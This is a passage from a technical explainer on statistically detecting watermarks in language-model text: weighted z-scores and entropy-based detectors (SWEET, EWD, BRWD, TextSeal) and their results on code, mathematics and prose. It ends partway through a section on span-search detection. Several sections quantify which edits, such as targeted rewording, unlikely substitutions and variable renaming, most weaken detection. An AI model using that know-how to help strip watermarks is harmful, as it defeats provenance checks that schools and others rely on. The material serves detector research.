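The follow-up paper also tested human rewriting. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students with writing experience and gave them different watermarked passages, which Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, had written in answer to questions from an internet forum. They asked the students to remove the watermark by rewriting the passages, while keeping the meaning and approximate length. The students were paid, and the best performers won one of three $100 gift certificates. All of them preserved the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

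The students weakened the watermark more than either machine paraphraser did, but the average score of their paraphrases still passed the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 after about 800 tokens.

A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.3. By the length formula, with the paper's standard γ of 0.25, texts of 800 tokens average that score when only about 31.5% of their tokens are green, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

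For a rough comparison, Gu and colleagues used the same γ and δ with one token of context on Llama 2 7B. Their unedited texts had a median z-score of about 8.6 at 200 tokens, so about 51% of the tokens were green. If the Vicuna passages started at a similar level, the students removed about three quarters of the surplus. The replacement rule predicts the same loss when an editor replaces half of all tokens at random. But chat models usually have less freedom in word choice, so the passages may have started with a weaker watermark and the students may have removed less.

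The students were trying to remove the watermark, which makes this a harder test than ordinary revision to fix the tone or correct a mistake. But 800 tokens is about 600 English words, longer than many texts people would want to check. Rewritten passages with the same share of green tokens but only 200 tokens long would have an average z-score of about 2.1. That is below the 2.33 threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so a detector using that threshold would miss more than half of them.

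## What equal token weights cost, and when they are the right choice

A KGW detector gives every token equal weight, although edits and low entropy leave some tokens with almost no watermark signal while others keep a strong one. Unequal weights can raise the z-score, but only if something other than the tokens' green or red labels indicates which ones carry the signal. When edits fall at random and nobody can locate them, the equally weighted count is the best test available.

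### A z-score with weights

Let b be 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and give each token a weight w. The weighted z-score is

z_w = Σ w(b − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w²)

*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for a detector that gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. If every weight is 1, Σw² equals T and the formula becomes the ordinary KGW z-score. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the z-score, so only their relative sizes matter.

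The denominator keeps the false positive rate unchanged when tokens are weighted. A weight of w multiplies a token's variance, γ(1 − γ), by w², and the denominator includes that factor, so the weighted score of unmarked text still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Unequal weights only work if they do not depend on the colours. They may depend on the words, because under the null hypothesis the text is fixed and the key is random. But a detector that gave extra weight to the greenest passage it could find would flag too many unmarked texts. The bell-curve approximation also gets worse when a few tokens have most of the weight, since the score then behaves like that of a much shorter text.

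### The best weights

The weights that give marked text the highest average score follow from a short derivation. If a marked token is green with probability γ + d, the average weighted score is

Σ wd / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w²)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this can be. If the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of its squares, then Σwd is at most the length of the list of weights times the length of the list of signals. It reaches this limit only when the two lists are proportional. The best weight for a token is therefore proportional to its signal d, and the highest possible average score is √(Σd² / (γ(1 − γ))).

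Equal weights give an average of Σd / √(γ(1 − γ)T). Dividing this by the highest possible average gives the loss factor:

loss factor = mean(d) / root-mean-square(d)

The root-mean-square is the square root of the average of d². The loss factor is 1 if all tokens carry the same signal, and it falls as the signal becomes more uneven. Since scores grow with the square root of length, a detector with equal weights needs 1/(loss factor)² times as much text to reach the same average score.

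Suppose half the positions in a text are flat and the other half have a nearly certain next token, like "Obama" after "Barack". With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the signals at these positions are 0.381 and 0.058, as in the earlier six-token example. Their mean is 0.22 and their root-mean-square is 0.27, so the loss factor is 0.81. Over 200 tokens, equal weights give an average score of 6.2 and the best weights give 7.7. The equal-weight detector would need about 54% more text to reach the same average score.

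If a share s of the tokens carry the same signal and the rest carry none, the loss factor is simply √s:

| Share of tokens with a signal | Loss factor | Length needed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 0.71 | 2 times |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 10% | 0.32 | 10 times |

The highest average score does not guarantee the highest power, because power also depends on how much the scores of marked texts vary. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, give this approximation for the equal-weight count:

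power ≈ Φ( (√T(μ − γ) − z*√(γ(1 − γ))) / √(cμ(1 − μ)) )

Here μ is the probability that a token in marked text is green, z* is the threshold, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The constant c allows for dependence between tokens.

For independent tokens with known signals, the most powerful test weights each token by ln[μ(1 − γ) / ((1 − μ)γ)], where μ = γ + d for that token. In the example, this gives a flat position 8.6 times the weight of an "Obama" position, while weights proportional to d give it 6.6 times the weight. The average scores differ by less than 0.1%, so an operator loses little by using weights proportional to d, which are simpler.

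### Random edits that nobody can locate

Most statistical work on edited text builds on *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024). It describes the evidence from each token as a pivotal statistic, a number computed from the token and the key. In unmarked text, this number has a known distribution, whatever the words are. The statistic is the token's number R in Aaronson's watermark and the token's colour in KGW.

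The same researchers extended the framework to human edits in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024). In their model, each position keeps its watermark signal with probability ε and otherwise behaves like unmarked text. For green lists, a token is then green with probability γ + εd. If an editor replaces a share r of the tokens at random, ε is (1 − r)^(h+1), the factor in the replacement rule.

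Suppose that d is the same everywhere and that each token loses its signal independently. An edited text then produces any particular sequence of G green and T − G red tokens with probability

(γ + εd)ᴳ (1 − γ − εd)ᵀ⁻ᴳ

For an unmarked text, the probability is γᴳ(1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᴳ. Neither expression depends on the order of the colours. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests, a threshold on the ratio of the marked probability to the unmarked one gives the highest power at any false positive rate. This ratio rises with G, so a threshold on G is equivalent. G is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information in the colours about whether the text is marked.

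Unequal weights can only weaken detection here, because they multiply the average score by mean(w)/root-mean-square(w), which is below 1 whenever the weights differ. Ignoring a random half of the tokens lowers the average score to 71% of its equal-weight value, and alternating weights of 1 and 3 lowers it to 89%.

Someone who knew which tokens had kept their signal could detect the watermark much better by scoring only those, but a token's colour gives very little help in finding them. If a quarter of the tokens in a flat text keep their signal, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a green token has a 37% chance of being one of them and a red token has a 7% chance. Selecting only the green tokens would therefore pick mostly ones that had lost their signal.

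*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under Aaronson's scheme, reliably locating even a few surviving tokens is strictly harder than detecting that the text contains some. It also proves that no method that judges each position by its own number can sort all the tokens correctly. These theorems do not cover green lists, but a token's colour gives less information than R, which can be extreme enough to single out one token.

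The detector cannot even tell from the colours how many tokens survived. If 69% of the tokens are green and γ is 0.5, half of them may have kept a signal of 0.38, or all of them may have a signal of 0.19. The detector therefore can't always distinguish a heavily edited story from an untouched factual answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that no method can estimate the surviving share from green-list colours alone when the model's probabilities are unknown. They also show that estimation is possible under mild conditions for watermarks with a continuous pivotal statistic.

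With a wide context, the green count is not quite a sufficient statistic, because one edit damages a run of h + 1 tokens and so leaves a faint pattern in the order of the colours. With h = 4, d = 0.3 and 14% of the tokens replaced, the correlation between neighbouring colours is only about 0.07, so a detector that uses only the count should lose very little information.

### Why sum tests fall short for some other watermarks

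A KGW detector is a sum test because it adds up one value per token. In their paper on human edits, Li and colleagues prove that such tests miss detectable watermarks in Aaronson's scheme, which statisticians call Gumbel-max. This result doesn't carry over to the KGW count because it depends on a feature that green lists lack.

The theorem concerns long texts in which the signal becomes rarer and weaker. In a text of n tokens, the share of tokens that keep their signal is about n^(−p), so a larger p means heavier editing. The probability left over after the model's most likely token is about n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text. A sum test works if p + q is below ½, while the best possible test works if 2p + q is below 1.

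In a text of 10,000 tokens, for example, a p of 0.25 means 10% of the tokens keep their signal. Ignoring constant factors, sum tests can then detect the watermark only until the model gives its top token a probability of about 0.9, while the best test works up to about 0.99.

The difference comes from rare, extreme values. When Aaronson's generator picks a token with a probability of 0.01, the token's R has a median of 0.993, whereas it would be 0.5 in unmarked text. A predictable text contains only a few such values, and a sum can bury them among thousands of ordinary ones. The test that Li and colleagues propose looks for them directly:

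1. It converts each token's R into a p-value, 1 − R.
2. It sorts the p-values.
3. At each level, it compares the share of p-values below that level with the share expected in unmarked text.
4. It takes the largest excess as its score, leaving out the most extreme p-values because they make the score unstable.

This is a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the whole distribution of values with the expected one. Its practical advantage depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities when low and flattens them when high. On texts of 400 unedited tokens from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.1, the sum tests missed about 60% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, while the best goodness-of-fit test missed about 30%. At a temperature of 0.7, Aaronson's sum did about as well on unedited text and slightly better after random edits.

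Which values were added mattered more than whether the test was a sum or a goodness-of-fit test. When Li and colleagues asked the model to recite poems and then replaced tokens at random, the best goodness-of-fit test tolerated an average of 39.5% replacement. Aaronson's sum, which adds −ln(1 − R), tolerated 38.0%, while a sum of ln R tolerated only 25.0%.

Goodness-of-fit tests don't improve detection for green lists, because each token has only two possible values and the tests reduce to the green count. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates eight such tests on three other watermarks and leaves out green lists for this reason. Changing the score function doesn't help either. Any function gives all green tokens one value and all red tokens another, so its sum is the green count on a different scale.

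The limit on sum tests does apply to one green-list variant. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the green and red lists but uses a second keyed number for each token to decide which list to draw from, so that the model's probabilities stay the same on average. The detector adds up these continuous numbers. Xie, Li and colleagues prove that this sum is worse than the best test in very long texts, but in their simulations it often performed best on short texts.

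*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, October 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about sum tests for OpenAI's textGrain. That scheme divides the vocabulary into blocks and picks one of a set of columns at random for each token. Key-dependent numbers in the column determine which blocks the scheme favours, and an "entropy budget" limits how far they can steer the choice. With a fixed number of columns, the default, no test can detect the mark beyond p + q = ½. A sum test reaches that limit, so it is optimal in this respect.

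| Watermark | Limit for the best test | Limit for a sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 2p + q = 1 | p + q = ½ |
| Maximal coupling | 2p + q = 1 | p + q = ½ |
| textGrain, fixed number of columns | p + q = ½ | p + q = ½ |
| textGrain, n^s columns and a large entropy budget | 2p + 2q − min(s, q) = 1 | p + q = ½ |
| KGW, colours only | p + q = ½ | p + q = ½ |

For maximal coupling, q describes how close the green list's total probability is to 1, rather than how close the top token's probability is to 1. The KGW row is a derivation and does not come from any of these papers. As text becomes more predictable, d shrinks in proportion to the probability left over after the top token. The average z-score is then proportional to n^(½−p−q), which grows with length only if p + q is below ½. Because the count is a sufficient statistic, no other test of the colours can do better.

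Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also find that when a fixed share of the tokens survives, the miss rate of textGrain's sum falls more slowly with text length than that of the best test. The table does not show this weakness. The KGW count does not have it if all tokens have the same signal, because the count is then equivalent to the most powerful test.

### Edits confined to part of the text

The green-token count is no longer sufficient when the damage is clustered. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, argue that paraphrasing affects some regions much more than others and that a global z-score dilutes the signal from the regions that survive. He and colleagues' remark that the order of the colours does not matter holds if damage is equally likely everywhere, but when damage is clustered, the order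 shows where the green tokens are concentrated. Li and colleagues likewise say that their model of edited text suits editing that is roughly uniform across positions.

Suppose a share f of the text stays fully marked and the rest has no signal. Someone who knew which tokens were marked could give them a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Equal weights give an average z-score only √f times as large, or half as large when f is 25%.

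For example, an 800-token document might contain one unedited passage of 200 watermarked tokens. At the signal strength of the main KGW test, the average z-score is 4.2 for the whole document and 8.4 for the passage alone. With a threshold of 4, a detector that scores the whole document would miss about four in ten such documents, while one that scores only the passage would miss almost none.

A real detector has to search for the passage and raise its threshold to account for every candidate it tests. An 800-token document contains 320,400 possible passages, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the z-score threshold from 4 to about 6.4. The 200-token passage would usually still exceed it, but a 50-token passage, with an average z-score of 4.2, usually would not.

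### Positions where the model has little choice

Uneven entropy lowers the z-score even in unedited text. Near-certain tokens add almost nothing to the expected surplus of green tokens, but each adds as much chance variation as any other token. A detector with access to a language model can identify these tokens by estimating how predictable each one was, which it can't do for random edits.

Lu and colleagues calculated how often detectors would miss a watermarked low-entropy text of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. They assumed that most positions were close to the minimum spike entropy and a few were much higher. The average spike entropy was 0.608, compared with 0.807 in the main KGW test. At a threshold of 2, the equal-weight detector would miss 84.1% of such texts. A detector that scored only the roughly 24 tokens with the highest entropy would miss 41.7%, and one whose weights rose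 steadily with entropy would miss 33.4%.

The loss factor for their assumed distribution is about 0.43, so the best weights would raise the average z-score from 1.0 to about 2.4, which is consistent with the drop in missed texts. The true gain is probably smaller, because the calculation uses the KGW theorem's lower bound on the green count. That bound understates the signal most at predictable positions, which makes the signal look more uneven than it is.

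The problem is smaller in ordinary prose. Ye found near-certain tokens at about 10% of positions in OPT-1.3B text and 18% in Qwen3-1.7B text. If those positions carried no signal and all others carried the same amount, the loss factors would be 0.95 and 0.91. Differences in signal among the remaining positions would lower both factors further.

Some analyses leave out this loss. Wang and colleagues model each next-token distribution so that the green tokens' combined probability is always close to γ. Under that model, every token has the same signal, so equal weights lose nothing. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, their approximation predicts that 88% of tokens will be green. They report that this closely matches the green rates in their own tests, but in the main KGW test 80% of tokens were green.

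An operator can correct for entropy without changing the generator. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* notes that leaving low-entropy tokens out of the score improves the signal-to-noise ratio, and that this filter can be applied at detection alone. However, the detector must then run a language model.

An unlikely token should also get a higher weight than a likely one at the same position, because it is more likely to be green when it appears in marked text. At the "Obama" position, "Obama" is green 53% of the time when it appears. When one of the five unlikely tokens appears instead, it is green 91% of the time, because the bias often helped it displace "Obama". *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to sampling-based watermarks, giving larger weights to tokens to which the model assigned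 lower probabilities.

### When edits fall on the words that carry the signal

Editors tend to change the words that carry the strongest signal, and Li and colleagues tested an extreme version of this on Gumbel-max text. They used 400-token passages from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 1%. Power was 87.8% without edits and 64.7% after they replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms. When they instead replaced the 5% with the strongest signals, power fell to 30.2%. Choosing those tokens requires the key, so ordinary revision should reduce power less.

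For green lists, we can estimate the effect of an editor without the key using the earlier text with half flat and half "Obama" positions. If h is 0 and the editor replaces 20% of the tokens, all at flat positions, the average equal-weight score falls by 35%, from 6.2 to 4.1. With weights proportional to the original signals, the average falls by 39%, from 7.7 to 4.7. The weighted score loses a larger share because it relies more on the words that people change, but it is still higher. The equal-weight score would overtake it only after the editor had replaced 70% of the tokens at flat positions, when both averages would be about 2.4.

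Weights based on how unlikely each word is are more vulnerable, because the editor's own words may be unlikely too. Consider a 400-token text in which the model always gives one token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over thousands of others. One detector counts all tokens equally, and the other counts only those that were not the model's first choice. With γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and h = 0, their average scores are roughly as follows:

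| Text | All tokens | Unlikely tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 20% replaced with words drawn from the model's own probabilities | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 20% replaced with words the model considers unlikely | 2.5 | 2.4 |

If the new words are ones the model might have written, most are its top prediction, so the selective detector skips them. If they are all unlikely, the detector counts them all, although they carry no signal, and loses its whole advantage. This simple calculation leaves out the new words' effect on the model's later predictions, which could weaken the selective detector further.

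### How much editing better weights allow

Random edits that don't depend on entropy multiply every token's average signal by the same factor, (1 − r)^(h+1), so the equal-weight score and the best weighted score shrink at the same rate. Better weights give the text a higher initial score, so it takes more editing to bring the score down to the threshold.

Suppose that a text has an average equal-weight score of 8.4, as in the main KGW test, and a loss factor of 0.81, as in the half-flat example. The best weights would raise its average to 10.4. The average then falls to 4 when an editor has replaced the following share of the tokens:

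| Context width | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 52% | 62% |
| h = 1 | 31% | 38% |
| h = 4 | 14% | 17% |

With four tokens of context, ideal weights raise the share of edits the detector can tolerate by only about 3 percentage points. Shortening the context to one token while keeping equal weights raises it by 17 points.

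## Weighting tokens by how much watermark they can carry

The best weight for a token is proportional to its signal, which depends on how freely the model could choose at that position. The text doesn't record that freedom, but a detector can estimate it by running a language model over the prompt, if the operator still has it, and the text to compute the next-token probabilities at each position. The detectors SWEET, EWD and BRWD use these probabilities in different ways, and all three can score text from an ordinary KGW generator.

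### Dropping or discounting predictable tokens

Lee and co-authors designed SWEET in 2023 for program code. Its detector gives every token a weight of 1 or 0:

1. It computes the entropy at each position.
2. It drops every token whose entropy is below a fixed threshold.
3. It counts the green tokens among the rest and computes the usual z-score, with T as the number of tokens that remain.

SWEET also has its own generator, which adds the bias only at positions above the threshold. Lu and colleagues object that somebody has to set the threshold by hand from samples of human-written code, and that SWEET treats all the remaining tokens alike although their entropies vary widely. Their own detector, EWD (entropy-based text watermarking detection), uses a sliding scale:

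1. It computes the spike entropy S at each position.
2. It subtracts S_min, the lowest value that spike entropy can take. The difference is the token's weight.
3. It rebuilds the green lists from the key and adds up the weights of the green tokens.
4. It converts this sum into a weighted z-score.

Lu and colleagues argue for these weights on intuitive grounds, but they also follow from KGW's entropy theorem, by which a marked token is green with a probability of at least μS. Subtracting γ gives a lower limit on the signal:

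d ≥ μS − γ = μ(S − S_min)

The second step works because μ × S_min = γ. μ is γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) and S_min is (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) / e^δ, so everything except γ cancels when they are multiplied. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the product is 0.881 × 0.568 = 0.5. EWD's weights are therefore proportional to the smallest signal the theorem allows, and they would be the best possible weights if the theorem's limit were exact.

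The limit is too low at predictable positions, so EWD discounts them too much. In the six-token example, it gives a flat position 16 times the weight of the "Obama" position, although the true signal is only 6.6 times as large. The excess discount hardly affects the score. For a 200-token text split evenly between the two kinds of position, the average z-score is 6.2 with equal weights, 7.6 with SWEET, and 7.7 with either EWD or the best weights. Discounting predictable tokens matters much more here than finding their exact weights. Lu and colleagues also tried sigmoid and exponential weights, which beat SWEET on code as well.

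A sliding scale has a larger advantage when entropy varies gradually. In Lu and colleagues' calculation for low-entropy texts, described earlier, the miss rate was 33.4% for EWD, against 41.7% for SWEET and 84.1% for equal weights. These rates are more likely to be too high than too low, because the theorem's limit understates the green count, although Lu and colleagues present them as minimums.

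### Scoring how surprising a colour is

Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector*, object to any weighting by entropy, because it measures how easily the watermark could have changed a token, and a detector should measure whether it did. Suppose the most likely next token, "Obama", is red, and the text has a green token in its place. EWD almost ignores the green token because the position has little entropy. But an unmarked model would write a green token there 1.8% of the time and a marked one 11.9% of the time, so a green token is 6.6 times as likely in marked text.

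Huang and colleagues found many such tokens in 500 watermarked programs. Their detector, BRWD, makes use of them:

1. It rebuilds the green list at each position. It then adds up exp(logit) over the green tokens to get M_g, and over the red tokens to get M_r.
2. It gives the token the score s = δb − ln[(e^δ M_g + M_r) / (M_g + M_r)], where b is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.
3. It adds up the scores and flags the text if the sum is above a threshold.

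The score s is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the token's probability with the watermark divided by its probability without it. The bias multiplies a green token's term in the softmax by e^δ and leaves a red token's term unchanged, which accounts for δb. It also multiplies the softmax denominator by the factor in square brackets. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is marked are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios of its tokens. The sum of the scores therefore ranks texts by how likely they are to be marked, however common marked text is.

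If P is the green tokens' combined probability before the bias, the score simplifies to

s = δb − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)P)

The next table gives its values in the six-token example, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The last column shows what EWD adds for a green token or subtracts for a red one, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Position | P | BRWD, green token | BRWD, red token | EWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
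| Flat | 0.5 | +0.57 | −1.43 | ±0.16 |
| "Obama" is red | 0.018 | +1.89 | −0.11 | ±0.01 |
| "Obama" is green | 0.982 | +0.02 | −1.98 | ±0.01 |

A green token that displaces a red "Obama" counts more than three times as much as a green token at a flat position in BRWD, but only a sixteenth as much in EWD. "Obama" itself barely changes BRWD's sum, whatever its colour. In marked text, the "Obama" position adds an average of 0.070 to the log-likelihood ratio, compared with 0.007 if the detector uses only the token's colour.

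BRWD has no such advantage when the model's next-token distribution is flat over a large vocabulary. P then equals γ for every green list, so each token's score is δb minus the same constant. Over T tokens, the scores sum to δ times the number of green tokens, minus T times that constant. Thresholding this sum is equivalent to thresholding the green count, so BRWD becomes the ordinary KGW detector.

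Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given model and prompt, no detector with the same false positive rate finds more marked texts than BRWD. In this theorem, a false positive is unmarked output from the same model that the detector flags as marked. Applying BRWD to human writing requires assuming that people choose words with the model's probabilities.

Huang and colleagues tested this assumption using a stand-in for human code, which Llama 2 7B wrote with random noise added to its logits. When the noise made this code about as unpredictable as real human code, the average scores of marked and unmarked code differed by 16 points under the assumption and by 89 points with the true probabilities. Some of the extra gap doesn't come from the watermark, because a detector that has the true probabilities can also recognise the noisy code by its wording, even if the other code has no watermark.

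BRWD also lacks the z-score's standard scale. Its scores depend on P, which changes with the key, so Huang and colleagues set its threshold from the scores of human-written answers. An operator would need suitable human-written samples for each kind of text.

### Results on code and mathematics

Lu and colleagues tested EWD on short Python programs that the code model StarCoder wrote for problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At a false positive rate of 1%, equal weights detected 11.5% of the watermarked MBPP programs, SWEET detected 40.9% and EWD detected 56.7%. On HumanEval, the rates were 33.1%, 45.5% and 46.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 1% false positive rate depends on one or two human-written answers, and the difference between SWEET and EWD could easily be due to chance.

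Huang and colleagues used newer models and added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They kept the same γ and δ but lowered the temperature to 0.2, which makes the output very predictable. The table shows the share of KGW-marked answers that each detector found at a 1% false positive rate when given the original prompt.

| Model | Task | Equal weights | EWD | BRWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
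| DeepSeekMath-7B | GSM8K | 8.0% | 52.6% | 91.0% |
| StarCoder2-7B | HumanEval | 10.9% | 44.5% | 63.9% |
| StarCoder2-7B | MBPP | 8.0% | 35.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 73.4% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | HumanEval | 58.8% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | MBPP | 28.4% | 50.8% | 66.3% |

On the mathematics problems, BRWD raised detection for the specialised model from below 60% to over 90%. The gain was similar with SWEET's generator, where SWEET's own detector found 57.6% of the answers and BRWD found 92.8%. For the general-purpose Llama 2, a detector with equal weights already found most of the mathematics answers, and BRWD was hardly better than EWD. The specialised models probably give their most likely next token a higher probability, so equal weighting misses more of their answers and a better detector has more room to improve.

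A better detector can also let the operator use a weaker bias. On HumanEval with StarCoder2, BRWD detected 47.5% of the programs at a δ of 1.5, while a detector with equal weights detected only 19.1% at a δ of 2.5.

Weighting has little room to improve detection on ordinary prose. On news-style text from Llama 2, equal weights and EWD both detected 99.6% of the marked passages, and BRWD detected all of them. Ajith and colleagues adjusted KGW and EWD to the same detection rate on 50-token web texts, and both then did about the same harm on the classification tasks described earlier. A much weaker bias should have done less harm, so EWD probably did not allow one on such text.

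### The price of a better detector

Unlike the basic KGW detector, SWEET, EWD and BRWD all need a language model. *BiMarker* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a substitute model is impractical if its tokenizer differs from the generator's. BRWD also needs the bias δ, so an operator who varies δ between kinds of text would have to supply the right value for each text.

Weighting the tokens adds little computing time. On one graphics card, Lu and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds for equal weights and 0.08 for EWD on a 200-token text that took 9.5 seconds to generate. With a 7-billion-parameter model on an older card, Huang and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds for equal weights and 0.42 for BRWD.

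A missing prompt is a bigger problem. A school that set an exam question has the prompt, or most of it, but someone checking a program or an article usually doesn't. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with a generic instruction in its place, such as a request to solve a mathematics problem step by step. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell sharply:

| Model and task | EWD with prompt | EWD without | BRWD with prompt | BRWD without |
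|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | 52.6% | 11.6% | 91.0% | 27.3% |
| StarCoder2-7B, HumanEval | 44.5% | 24.6% | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B, MBPP | 35.1% | 17.1% | 43.6% | 28.9% |

The loss was largest for mathematics, probably because the numbers in the question make the numbers in the answer predictable. Without the question, those numbers look like free choices, so the detector gives them more weight. The loss was smaller for longer texts, which supply more of their own context. Lu and colleagues saw a similar drop on MBPP. Their results imply that, at a 5% false positive rate, EWD's detection rate fell from 74% to about 45%, while the rate with equal weights stayed at 35%.

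TextSeal, Meta's version of Aaronson's watermark, shows how much a small substitute model can recover. It has no green lists, but its evidence also depends on entropy, and its detector multiplies each token's score by

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

Here H is the standard entropy at that position, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. The most predictable token therefore keeps a tenth of the weight of the least predictable one. Sander and colleagues compared two sources for H, the 27-billion-parameter model that wrote the text and a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters from the same family:

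| Weights | Median p-value | Time per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 ms | none |
| Entropy from the small model | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| Entropy from the generator | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

The small model provides about 40% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, and uses a thirty-fifth of the memory. On a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, the weighted test's false positive rate never exceeded its nominal rate.

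*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up paper, explains that such a test is valid with any auxiliary model because the weights do not use the key. A poor model can therefore weaken detection, but it cannot cause extra false alarms. The paper also applied the weights to several sampling-based watermarks, including SynthID-Text and its own version of OpenAI's textGrain. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, weighting raised detection of 200-token answers by 4–23 percentage points for every watermark. On one model, detection of the original TextSeal rose from 53% to 76%.

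Weighting tokens more steeply by entropy does not always improve detection. Sander and colleagues compared several weight functions for TextSeal in tests of whether a model had been trained on watermarked text. The square root of the normalised entropy gave the strongest result, while raw entropy was no better than equal weights. They suggest that steep functions give too much weight to a few noisy positions with extreme entropy.

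### What the weights do after edits

After an edit, the detector must estimate its weights from the edited text. In the earlier example, an editor changed "modest budget" to "small budget". The entropy before "small" depends only on the preceding words, so EWD gives "small" the same high weight it would have given "modest", although the new word carries no signal. If each green list depends on the one preceding token, "budget" has lost its signal too, but its weight does not reflect the loss. The edit also changes the model's predictions later in the sentence, so it can shift the weights of words the editor left alone.

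Entropy therefore shows where the watermark was probably strong when the model wrote the text, but not which tokens the editor replaced. Any advantage after editing has to come from the higher score the text had before the edits.

Lu and colleagues tested this by translating watermarked news passages from English into French and back. These are the shares that each detector still found:

| Detector | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
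|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 89.4% | 95.0% |
| SWEET | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| EWD | 90.0% | 94.2% |

The other news test used 200 passages, so EWD's lead at the 1% rate amounts to about one passage. The result is weak evidence about predictable text, because equal weighting already detected 98.5% of unedited news passages, leaving EWD almost no room to improve.

The weights do make a difference for code. Huang and colleagues edited each MBPP program by replacing half of its variable names with random strings of two to five characters, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

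| Detector | Unedited, 1% false positives | Renamed, 1% | Unedited, 5% | Renamed, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.0% | 5.5% | 24.3% | 13.6% |
| EWD | 35.1% | 15.9% | 66.4% | 29.9% |
| BRWD | 43.6% | 14.8% | 91.3% | 47.0% |

Both model-based detectors still found more of the edited programs than equal weights did, but they lost a larger share of their detections. At the 1% rate, equal weights lost about a third, EWD more than half and BRWD two thirds. BRWD no longer led EWD at that rate, but it still did at 5%. When Huang and colleagues renamed every variable, detection at the 1% rate fell to 3.2% for equal weights, 7.2% for EWD and 6.7% for BRWD.

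BRWD is probably more exposed because the model hardly expects random names. If an editor puts an unexpected word in the "Obama" position, its colour is random, but BRWD may add 1.89 for it or subtract 1.98. EWD adds or subtracts only 0.01 there, because its weight does not depend on which word appears.

BRWD's formula compares text that is marked throughout with text that is not marked at all, and an edited text is neither. If each token keeps its signal with probability ε, its likelihood ratio changes from e^s to

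1 − ε + εe^s

With ε at 0.5, the largest penalty in the six-token example shrinks from −1.98 to −0.56, while the largest reward shrinks only from 1.89 to 1.34. In an untouched text, a red token where green was nearly certain is strong evidence against a watermark, but in an edited text, an editor may have put it there. Huang and colleagues didn't include this correction, and an operator using it would have to guess ε in advance.

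The most recent edit tests, in *TextSeal2*, do not settle whether entropy weights help detect edited text, because Sander and colleagues tested those weights only on unedited text. With equal weights, they detected 92% of unedited 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. That fell to 64% after they randomly replaced 10% of the words, 27% after they replaced 20%, and 6% after another model paraphrased the text.

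## Searching for marked passages inside edited or mixed documents

Token position can sometimes show which tokens an editor replaced, which entropy weights cannot do. If someone pastes a marked paragraph into a report or rewrites half of a marked answer, the surviving green tokens lie close together. A detector can look for a stretch with more of them than chance would predict and score only that stretch.

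### The highest-scoring span

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a detector of this kind, WinMax, in their follow-up paper. It computes the z-score of every unbroken span of tokens and reports the largest. Let pₖ be the number of green tokens among the first k. The span from token i + 1 to token j then contains pⱼ − pᵢ green tokens, and

z_WinMax = max over i < j of [(pⱼ − pᵢ) − γ(j − i)] / √(γ(1 − γ)(j − i))

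WinMax works on ordinary KGW text, so the operator can adopt it without changing the generator.

Suppose a 600-token document contains one marked passage of 150 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and the same signal per token as in the main KGW test. On average, the two scores are:

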